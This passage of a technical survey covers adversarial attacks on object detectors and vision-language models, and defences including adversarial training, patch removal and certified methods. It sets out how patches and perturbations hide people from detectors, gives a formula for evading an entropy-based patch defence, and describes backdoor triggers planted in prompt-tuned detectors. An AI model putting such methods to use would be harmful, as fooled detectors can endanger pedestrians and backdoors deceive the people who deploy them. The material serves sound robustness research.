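DINO with a large Swin backbone, the combination that held up well in the 2026 benchmark, lost 87% of its mAP to the standard attack and 96% to the vanishing version. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it lost 89% and 97%, so the much larger backbone made little difference. DETA and the billion-weight EVA model kept more of their accuracy under the standard attack, but the vanishing version reduced all twelve detectors to 5.1% or less.

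AFOG's most common failure was leaving the main subject of the image intact. In two examples with DETR, the map concentrated on the wrong pixels, such as those around a distant person.

Yahn and colleagues also collected published results for five attacks computed on surrogates. The attacks reduced DETR's mAP to between 12.7% and 28.6%, and that of a detector with a Swin backbone to between 42.3% and 50.7%. Winter and colleagues found a similar pattern with different attacks and images. The collected results come from another research group, so the clean scores may not exactly match those in the table.

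### Small changes that undo an attack

Some attacks stop working after a minor change to the image or the software. Winter and colleagues used AFOG with a budget of 30 to reduce DETR's mAP on VOC from 80.3% to 13.2%. The attack resizes each image before changing its pixels. When the researchers returned the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.6%.

Resizing can cancel an attack because it averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attacker doubles an image's width and height and changes four adjacent pixel values by +8, −8, +8 and −8. Shrinking the image back averages the four pixels into one, so the changes cancel. A change of +8 to all four would survive.

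AFOG's white-box results therefore apply best to an attacker who can insert an image at the exact size the network processes. But the resizing test does not show that DETR is robust, because the attack did not account for resizing. An attacker could include resizing in the optimisation, as makers of printed patterns do with changes in size and angle.

TOG's effectiveness depends even on which implementation of a detector it attacks. Its untargeted attack was far weaker on a second implementation of YOLOv3 than on the one TOG's developers used, and Winter and colleagues found that the targeted versions transferred even less well. The scores are mAP on VOC, in percent.

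| Attack | TOG's YOLOv3 | Second YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The second YOLOv3 lost only 22% of its mAP to the untargeted attack, a smaller share than DINO lost to OSFD. An attacker with the second YOLOv3's weights could presumably defeat it as easily as the first, so the smaller loss doesn't show that this copy of a 2018 detector is robust. For the same reason, poor transfer to DINO is weak evidence that DINO is robust.

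Chow and colleagues, who developed TOG, found that transfer also depends on the source model. Images computed on SSD transferred better than those computed on Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues left TOG and AFOG out of their main benchmark because they transferred or survived resizing poorly. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of attackers who lack access to the target, but it also removed the only attack Winter and colleagues had computed directly on a transformer detector.

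### Patches on recent YOLO models

Patches have to work on many images and at many sizes, so they may depend less on the details of one network. Bayer and colleagues computed patches on YOLOv10 and tested them on 21 undefended models from the YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLOv12 series. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of a person's box. The patches also affected models other than the one they were computed on.

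Bayer and colleagues then trained YOLOv10 to resist a patch, computed a new patch on the trained detector and repeated the process. The second patch was much more effective than the first against the 21 models. When each round of training used only the newest patches, later patches tended to transfer less well. Bayer and colleagues suggest that repeated training may have made YOLOv10's internal features less like those of the undefended models.

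All 21 models belong to the YOLO family and were trained on COCO, so transferring patches between them is easier than transferring patches from YOLOv3 to DINO. Bayer and colleagues also report only averages over the 21 models, so we can't tell whether the newest versions resisted the patches better.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared two recent versions directly, along with text-prompted detectors and small multimodal language models. They computed a separate patch for each of eleven models and pasted it digitally onto the person in each of 331 new images. They designed the patches to account for printing and changes in angle, but did not print them.

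The success rate is calculated only from images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey control patch of the same size. If a model finds the person in 80 of 100 images with the grey patch, and the adversarial patch makes it fail in 20 of those 80, the success rate is 20 / 80 = 25%.

The table divides the failures by whether there was no box, a box around the patch or a box somewhere else. The last column gives the success rate on street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, which was not used to compute the patches. All values are percentages.

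| Model | Type | Attack success | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere | Success on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | fixed classes | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | fixed classes | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | fixed classes | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | text-prompted | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | text-prompted | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 |
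| Grounding DINO, base | text-prompted | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | language model | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | language model | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | language model | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | language model | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | language model | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

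YOLO26s resisted its patch better than YOLO11s did, especially on the Waymo images. However, the comparison used only one patch per model, and both models failed on every countable image in the part of the test set showing people in patterned T-shirts. YOLO-World did much better than either version of Grounding DINO, so accepting text prompts does not by itself make a detector more or less robust.

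Liang and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.5 for detectors with fixed classes and 0.3 for text-prompted ones, which complicates comparisons between the two types. If the confidence score for a person fell to 0.4, that person would disappear from YOLO26s's output but remain in YOLO-World's.

### Models that write their boxes as text

The language models' results depend heavily on how they write a box. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special marker. The attack makes this marker less likely, and without it the model writes no box. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack has no single marker to suppress. They usually still return a box, but it may be in the wrong place.

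The low success rates for these three models may partly reflect the choice of attack. Liang and colleagues did not test attacks that try to shift a box's coordinates instead of preventing the box. Many of the boxes counted as correct also fitted poorly. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the success rate against Qwen3-VL from 20.1% to 95.6%, but against InternVL3 only from 57.7% to 62.8%.

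Small changes in wording could reverse the ranking. With the patch unchanged, one rephrased request raised the patch's success rate against MiniCPM-V from 9.2% to 42.7%. Another lowered the rate against InternVL3 from 57.7% to 28.0%. A patch computed for one request may work much better or worse on another, so a single success rate is weak evidence of how easily a model can be fooled when users can question it in many ways.

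Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because a robot or car can notice when a model returns nothing. But an empty list is also the correct output for an empty street, so it reveals a failure only if the system already expects a person to be there. A misplaced box can also mislead a car that estimates distance from box size, since the car could treat a small patch as a person far away.

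Some newer systems also rely on public components that an attacker can study. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks a model using only its image encoder. One test used ReCLIP, which uses CLIP's encoder to locate the object a phrase describes. With a budget of only 2, the attack reduced ReCLIP's score on a standard set of such phrases from 48.2% to 27.1%. ReCLIP was not very accurate to begin with, so this result does not show how well the attack would work on a strong text-prompted detector.

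An attacker can also tamper with a detector before anyone uses it. Developers often adapt Grounding DINO or GLIP to a new task by training a small set of prompts, which are lists of numbers added to the model's input. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes how an attacker can train these prompts so that a small visual trigger makes objects vanish or change class. The detector still works well on images without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the problem.

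## What protects a detector, and at what cost?

Developers can defend a detector by training it on attacked images, by removing suspicious parts of an image before detection, or by adding a procedure that limits what any attacker can do. Researchers have studied these defences much less for detectors than for classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven surveys of defences, including itself, only two of which cover object detection.

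### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ max of L(x + δ, θ, y) over all changes δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The attack has to be rerun for every batch, because image changes computed against earlier weights may have little effect on the current model.

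With a detector, the trainer also has to decide which loss to attack. An attack on the sum of the classification and localisation losses can be weak, because the two losses partly pull pixels in opposite directions. Zhang and Wang therefore attack each loss separately and train on the more harmful of the two images. For every training image, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget.
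2. From that starting point, take one gradient-sign step of size ε that raises the classification loss, and project the result back into the budget.
3. From the same starting point, take one such step that raises the localisation loss, and project again.
4. Compute the total loss on both images and keep the image with the higher total.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on that image.

Suppose the classification attack on a picture of a dog produces a classification loss of 4.0 and a localisation loss of 0.8, and the localisation attack produces 1.5 and 2.5. The totals are 4.8 and 4.0, so the detector trains on the first image. For another picture, the localisation attack may produce the higher total. Each update needs about three backward passes through the network instead of one.

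Zhang and Wang tested this on SSD with VOC images and a budget of 8. The scores are mAP in percent.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localisation loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of both losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Worse of the two images | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

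Choosing the worse image gave the best score against classification attacks and nearly the best against localisation attacks. Attacking the sum gave the lowest clean score. Even the best version lost a third of its clean mAP, and an attack could still remove much of the rest. On COCO, the same defence lowered SSD's clean mAP from 39.8% to 27.8% and raised its score under the RAP attack from 2.8% to 16.5%.

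### What smaller attack steps revealed

A defence's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to break it. Li and colleagues re-tested earlier defences as part of their study of backbones, and found that researchers had mostly used one-step attacks or a form of PGD whose step size equals the whole perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image can change a pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8. With a step of 2, it can also change the value by ±2, ±4 or ±6, and it can correct a bad step without undoing the whole change. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes, found that a quarter of the budget worked best, and ran 20 steps of that size against each defence.

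The largest change was in the results for the detector that Dong, Wei and Lin presented in 2022. It has a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether an image is clean or attacked, and filters that adjust to that estimate. The design seemed to avoid the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. Dong and colleagues had reported an AP50 of 41.5% under a classification attack. When Li and colleagues took the published code and weights, kept the attack budget at 8 and changed only the step size, AP50 fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended SSD.

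Li and colleagues found that the discriminator reacted only to large changes, so an attack made in several small updates could evade it. This would also explain the high score on clean images. A detector that treats an attacked image as clean processes it much as an undefended detector would, and fails in the same way.

Here are the results on VOC under the classification attack, as AP50 in percent:

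| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain adversarial training (sum of losses) | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| Attack weighted by class frequency | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |
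| Plain, with an adversarially pre-trained backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Zhang and Wang's method still gave real protection in Li and colleagues' tests, but it lost its advantage over plain adversarial training. In Zhang and Wang's own tests it had led by almost 11 points under this kind of attack, while in Li and colleagues' tests it was about a point behind. The stronger attack may not be the only reason, because Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean VOC images. Still, there is now little evidence that choosing between two losses is worth the trouble.

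A weak test can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe defensive distillation, an early defence that cut one attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%. It did so by shrinking the gradients that the attack used, by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Changes to the image that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by using another loss with a usable gradient.

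The same caution applies to the 32.2% in the last row. Any score under attack is an upper limit, since someone may later find a stronger attack. Li and colleagues' attack at least used the gradient of the complete defended detector, which makes it adaptive.

### A robust backbone

For the last row of the table, Li and colleagues started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Most of the gain over plain adversarial training came from this backbone, and the rest from how they trained the detector afterwards.

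Further training can easily destroy the backbone's robustness. Li and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, for the backbone alone:

| Learning rate of the backbone | Clean AP50 | AP50 under classification attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| One tenth of the usual rate | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| One fifth of the usual rate | 63.4 | 28.5 |
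| Usual rate | 54.2 | 21.2 |

At the usual learning rate, the detector was hardly more robust than one built on an ordinary backbone. With the backbone frozen, training changed only the parts that turn features into boxes and labels, and the detector still reached 30.0%, so nearly all of the robustness must have come from pre-training on ImageNet.

This fits the group's comparison of detector designs, in which the backbone mattered more than the head. Li and colleagues also computed attacks on one defended detector and tried them on others. The attacks transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone than between those that shared a head. They suggest this is because a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers of a network. If the backbone lets it grow, the head receives badly distorted features, which training the head can do little to correct.

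They then used the finding to redesign the detectors, giving them a ConvNeXt-T backbone with three extra blocks, and a smaller head. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, with a budget of 4, this raised AP50 under attack from 32.4% to 33.3% and clean AP50 from 55.4% to 56.5%. It also cut the number of weights from 45.3 million to 38.5 million and left the speed at about 25 images per second. A one-stage detector and a DETR-family detector improved in the same way. The gains are only a point or two, but the redesign improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

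Adversarial training can be slow because a ten-step attack on every image multiplies the work. Li and colleagues avoided most of this extra work with "free" adversarial training. A backward pass yields gradients for both the weights and the pixels, but ordinary training discards the pixel gradients. The free method shows the detector the same batch several times in a row, each time using both sets of gradients to update the weights and add to the attack. To keep the total work constant, it makes fewer passes through the dataset.

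With four repeats per batch, Faster R-CNN scored 69.7% on clean images and 32.2% under attack. Full adversarial training with a ten-step attack gave nearly the same scores, 68.9% and 32.4%, but took ten times as long. Two repeats raised the clean score to 75.7% but lowered the score under attack to 25.7%. Six repeats gave 64.7% and 31.1%, both lower than with four.

Li and colleagues estimate that adversarially training a backbone on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, although several such backbones are free to download. A defended detector processes an image as quickly as an undefended one of the same design, so the lasting drawback is lower accuracy on clean images.

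### Mixing two kinds of attack

The 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues tested a simpler form of adversarial training. They applied published attacks to the VOC training images once, then trained existing detectors further on the altered images. This let them compare how well different attacks worked as training material.

Training on OSFD, which distorts internal features and mostly produces false and missing boxes, gave the best protection of any single attack on balance. Training on EBAD, which changes labels, protected well against other label-changing attacks but much less well against OSFD. Winter and colleagues then trained on a mix of the two, never using the same photograph twice. The table shows the results for YOLOv3 as mAP in percent. It includes CAA, a second label-changing attack that none of these detectors was trained on. EBAD has a budget of 50 here, strong enough to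 distort the images visibly.

| Further training on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Mean of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 17.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 62.6 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 60.7 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

Training on the mixture worked better on average than training on either attack alone, though not on every test. The resulting detector was 0.2 points behind the OSFD-trained detector against OSFD, and 1.2 points behind the EBAD-trained one against EBAD. But it had neither of their gaps in protection, and it did best of the three against CAA. The pattern was the same for Faster R-CNN, where the detector trained on EBAD scored 33.7% against OSFD and the one trained on the mixture scored 65.8%.

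When three quarters of the training images were clean and the rest carried the CAA attack, YOLOv3's clean mAP rose by 2 points, but its score against OSFD dropped from 53.0% to 23.0%. Winter and colleagues conclude that training on attacked images alone is better. Their OSFD results support this less strongly, since a detector still scored 64.1% against OSFD when only a quarter of its training images carried that attack.

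These scores come with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. They look far better than Li and colleagues' 32.2%, but they measure something different. Winter and colleagues say they tested the defended detectors against the same attacks as before. They don't describe computing new test images on those detectors, and their numbers suggest that they reused the old ones.

The detector trained on OSFD scores 73.5% on clean images but 73.9% on images with a weaker version of CAA. This suggests that the attack was not computed on that detector, because such an attack would be unlikely to improve its score. Another sign is that further training on clean images, which is not a defence, raised YOLOv3's score against a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the training and test images, but the clean score stayed at 75.8%. A simpler explanation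 is that the training changed the weights, so the old attack images no longer fitted them. This would also explain why OSFD, which transfers well between models, lost almost none of its strength.

If the test images were indeed fixed, the benchmark measured how well the detectors resist attacks computed on an earlier or different model. Such attacks were much easier to resist in Zhang and Wang's experiments. Their defended SSD had a mAP of 48.0% on clean images. It fell to 28.5% when they ran a version of DAG directly on it, but scored between 49.1% and 49.5% when they computed the attack on five other networks. The benchmark's ranking of training mixtures may well be right for an attacker without access to the new weights. An attacker who has them could do much more damage than the table suggests, probably with a smaller budget.

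### Finding and removing patches

None of this training deals directly with patches, which can change pixels by any amount. Developers can add patches to the training images, and Winter and colleagues mention one method, Meta Adversarial Training, that does this for universal patches. A more common approach relies on the patch being visible. It finds the patch, removes it and runs an ordinary detector on what is left.

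Winter and colleagues describe three such defences, which look for different signs of a patch:

- **Segment and Complete** trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then uses a shape-completion algorithm in dealing with the marked area. It learns from noisy-looking patches, so it is less effective against patches that resemble ordinary pictures.
- **Jedi** looks for regions with unusually high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, then refines the outline of the region.
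- **PAD** needs no training. It looks for regions that have nothing to do with the rest of the scene and that differ sharply from their immediate surroundings.

Entropy is easy to calculate. If p_i is the share of pixels in a region that have brightness level i, then

H = − Σ p_i log₂(p_i)

A uniformly bright region of clear sky has an entropy of 0 bits. A region in which 16 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of log₂(16) = 4 bits, and one with 64 equally common levels has 6 bits. Adversarial patches tend to be crowded with contrasting colours, so a threshold of, say, 5 bits might separate them from a road or a wall. It might also pick out leaves, gravel or a patterned dress. A defence that erases the dress could hide the person wearing it even when there is no attack.

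An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the optimisation. Let R be the removal step, S the detector's score for the person and H₀ the entropy threshold. The attacker then looks for a patch p that minimises

S( R(image with p) ) + λ · max( 0, H(p) − H₀ )

The first term rewards patches that still hide the person after the defence has run. The second penalises patches that the defence would detect, and λ sets the balance between them. With a threshold of 5 bits, the attacker could restrict the patch to 16 brightness levels, which limits its entropy to 4 bits, so the defence leaves it in place. Against PAD, the attacker would instead penalise differences between the patch and its surroundings. The removal step usually either keeps or deletes each pixel, which gives no useful gradient. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth curve during the optimisation, as Sharif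 and colleagues did with the thresholds in Viola-Jones.

These extra conditions leave the attacker with fewer patches to choose from, so the defence may still make the attack weaker or harder to carry out. The size of this effect has to be measured by experiment, and tests with old patches can't measure it. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, made this complaint about the only earlier patch defence for detectors they knew of. Its developers had tested it with a patch in the corner of the image, computed without regard to the defence.

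SCEME, a related defence that Winter and colleagues also review, looks for objects that do not fit their context, such as a boat on a motorway. A later attack called ADC fools the detector and the context check together. Defences that remove adversarial textures also have trouble with clothing, because deleting a texture that covers a whole coat deletes most of the person. The 2025 study *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* found that one outfit can defeat several defences.

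Simpler filters have similar problems. JPEG compression removes some fine detail and can weaken an attack by accident, as resizing did with AFOG, but Winter and colleagues do not consider it a complete defence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise write that no single defence for classifiers covers every threat.

### Guarantees against small changes

A certified defence provides a proof that, for a particular image, no change within stated limits can alter the detector's result by more than a stated amount. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within those limits.

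Chiang and colleagues developed the first such defence for detectors, median smoothing, in 2020. It works with any detector and needs no retraining. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and runs the detector on all of them. The final position of each box edge is the median of its positions in the noisy copies.

A small change to the image cannot move the median far, because the noise largely drowns it out. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker's change has a Euclidean size of at most ε, the attacked median must lie between two percentiles of the results on the clean image:

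from the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile to the Φ(ε/σ) percentile

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ε is half of σ, these are Φ(−0.5) = 31% and Φ(0.5) = 69%.

Suppose that across the noisy copies of the clean image, the left edge of a dog's box has a median position of 121 pixels, with the 31st percentile at 118 and the 69th at 124. Then no change of size ε can move the median below 118 or above 124. If the other edges have the same margins and the box measures 100 by 100 pixels, the attacked box has an IoU of at least 0.88 with the original. The guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty, because the defender can run the detector on only a limited number of noisy copies.

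The limits are severe. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 pixel values, so changing every value by 1 gives a Euclidean size of √270,000, or about 520. If the noise has a standard deviation of 64, a quarter of the full pixel range, and ε is half of that, the guarantee covers changes up to a size of 32. Spread evenly, this is 32 / 520 = 0.06 per pixel value. To cover every change within the usual budget of 8 per pixel value, ε would have to be 8 × 520 = 4,160. At the same ratio, the noise would need a standard deviation of 8,320, more than 30 times the full pixel range, which would leave nothing of the picture.

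Li and colleagues describe certified methods of this kind as working only with "quite tiny perturbations". These methods also lower the detector's accuracy, because it has to find objects in noisy images, and they are slow, because it has to run once for every noisy copy of an image. At 20 milliseconds each, a thousand copies take 20 seconds.

### DetectorGuard: detect the object or raise an alarm

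Patches suit proofs better, because a patch can change only a limited area. In an ordinary network, even a small patch can affect features across the whole image. Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard limits this spread with a second network that has small receptive fields, meaning that each of its features depends on only a small square of pixels. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring features s pixels apart, the number of features the patch can reach in each direction is at most

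(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

If each feature has a receptive field of 33 pixels and features are spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 8 × 8 = 64 in total. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has 52 × 52 = 2,704 features, so the patch cannot affect more than 97% of them. With a receptive field of 400 pixels, the same patch could corrupt them all.

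The second network slides a window over the features and decides whether each window contains an object. Every feature in the window contributes to a score for each class, and DetectorGuard sets any negative contribution to zero. Otherwise a patch could give a few features a contribution of −1,000 and outweigh all the others. Suppose a window of 10 by 10 features covers a dog, and each feature adds 0.5 to the "dog" score, for a total of 50. If a patch corrupts 64 of these features, it can at most cancel their contributions, which leaves 36 × 0.5 = 18. With a threshold of 15, the window still counts as an object. A patch of 48 pixels could reach all 100 features and lower the score to zero, so DetectorGuard would offer no guarantee for that patch size.

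This network is too inaccurate to serve as a detector. Xiang and Mittal note that robust classifiers of this type lose more than 20% of their accuracy on ImageNet. DetectorGuard therefore keeps an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN, and uses the second network only to check it:

- If both find something in the same place, DetectorGuard reports the ordinary detector's box.
- If only the ordinary detector finds something, DetectorGuard still reports the box, because the second network often misses objects.
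- If only the second network finds a sizeable cluster of object-like windows, DetectorGuard raises an alarm.

On clean images, the output is then almost always the same as the ordinary detector's. Xiang and Mittal report a loss of less than 1% on VOC, COCO and a driving dataset. The extra computation is small because the second network computes its features once and reuses them for every window.

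The guarantee applies to one object at a time. For each object that DetectorGuard finds on the clean image, a checking program goes through every permitted patch position and cancels all contributions that a patch there could corrupt. If a large enough cluster remains in every case, the program certifies the object, which means that no patch of that size in those positions can hide it without setting off the alarm, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. Xiang and Mittal consider patches on the object, close to it and far from it separately. Patches on the object are the hardest to rule out because they corrupt the features that reveal it.

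"Certified" has a weak meaning here, because an alarm counts as a success even though it replaces the list of boxes. The alarm signals that something is wrong but doesn't show where the pedestrian is. A car could brake in response, but an alarm would have no obvious use in a camera that counts visitors. An attacker might also set off alarms on purpose, with a pattern that only the second network detects as an object.

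To keep the loss of performance on clean images small, Xiang and Mittal tune the second network to avoid false alarms, so most of its errors are missed objects. DetectorGuard can tolerate these misses in normal use, but it cannot certify an object that the second network misses.

### ObjectSeeker: cover the patch without finding it

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) aims to return the object itself. It tries many masks, without knowing the patch's shape, size or position, and runs an ordinary detector on what remains of the image each time. At least one mask should cover the whole patch and leave enough of the object visible.

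A simplified example uses masks that blank out everything on one side of a straight line. An image 600 pixels wide and 400 high, with lines every 100 pixels, has five vertical and three horizontal lines. Each line gives two masks, one for each side, so the detector runs 17 times, including once on the unmasked image. A pedestrian stands between x = 420 and x = 480, with the head at y = 50 and the feet at y = 350. The patch measures 60 by 60 pixels.

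| Position of the patch | A mask that covers it | What remains of the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the pedestrian (x 320–380, y 220–280) | everything left of x = 400 | all of the body |
| Closer (x 350–410, y 220–280) | everything below y = 200 | the upper half |
| On the chest (x 420–480, y 120–180) | everything above y = 200 | the lower half |

In the second row, the mask from the first row would leave a 10-pixel-wide strip of the patch, and the next vertical line would remove the pedestrian too. A horizontal mask still works if the detector can recognise a person from the upper half. In the third row, the detector has to recognise a person from the hips and legs.

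The proof works because once a mask covers the patch, the masked image is the same whatever the patch contained, so the detector must give the same output. The defender can take a clean image, apply the mask and see whether the detector finds the pedestrian. If every permitted position of the patch is covered by some mask that passes this test, no pattern in any of those positions can prevent the detection. As with DetectorGuard, this holds against an attacker who knows the defence and has all the weights.

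The right mask is unknown, so the defence has to combine the boxes from all the masks. Ordinary NMS with a limit of 0.5 would keep both the full box around the pedestrian and a box around the upper half, because their IoU is only 0.5. A better rule would check how much of the smaller box lies inside the larger one, which in this case is all of it. Masks can also cause new mistakes, for example when half a bench looks like a chair. Every additional mask takes time. At 20 milliseconds per run, the 17 runs in the example take 340 milliseconds if they run one after another. With finer lines, the defence would certify more objects but take longer.

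As with DetectorGuard, the certificate covers individual objects rather than the detector as a whole. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, the detector finds 90 of them on clean images, and 40 pass the check for every patch position. The guarantee then covers 40% of the pedestrians. The other 50 that the detector finds may still be hard to hide, but the proof does not guarantee that, and an attacker can choose which of them to target.

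Both defences address only attacks that hide objects, so neither guarantees protection against a printed pattern that creates a false stop sign. Xiang and Mittal also limit their proof to a single patch. In the masking example, a second patch is enough to defeat the method. If one patch is to the left of the pedestrian at head height and the other is to the right at foot height, every mask that covers both also covers the pedestrian.
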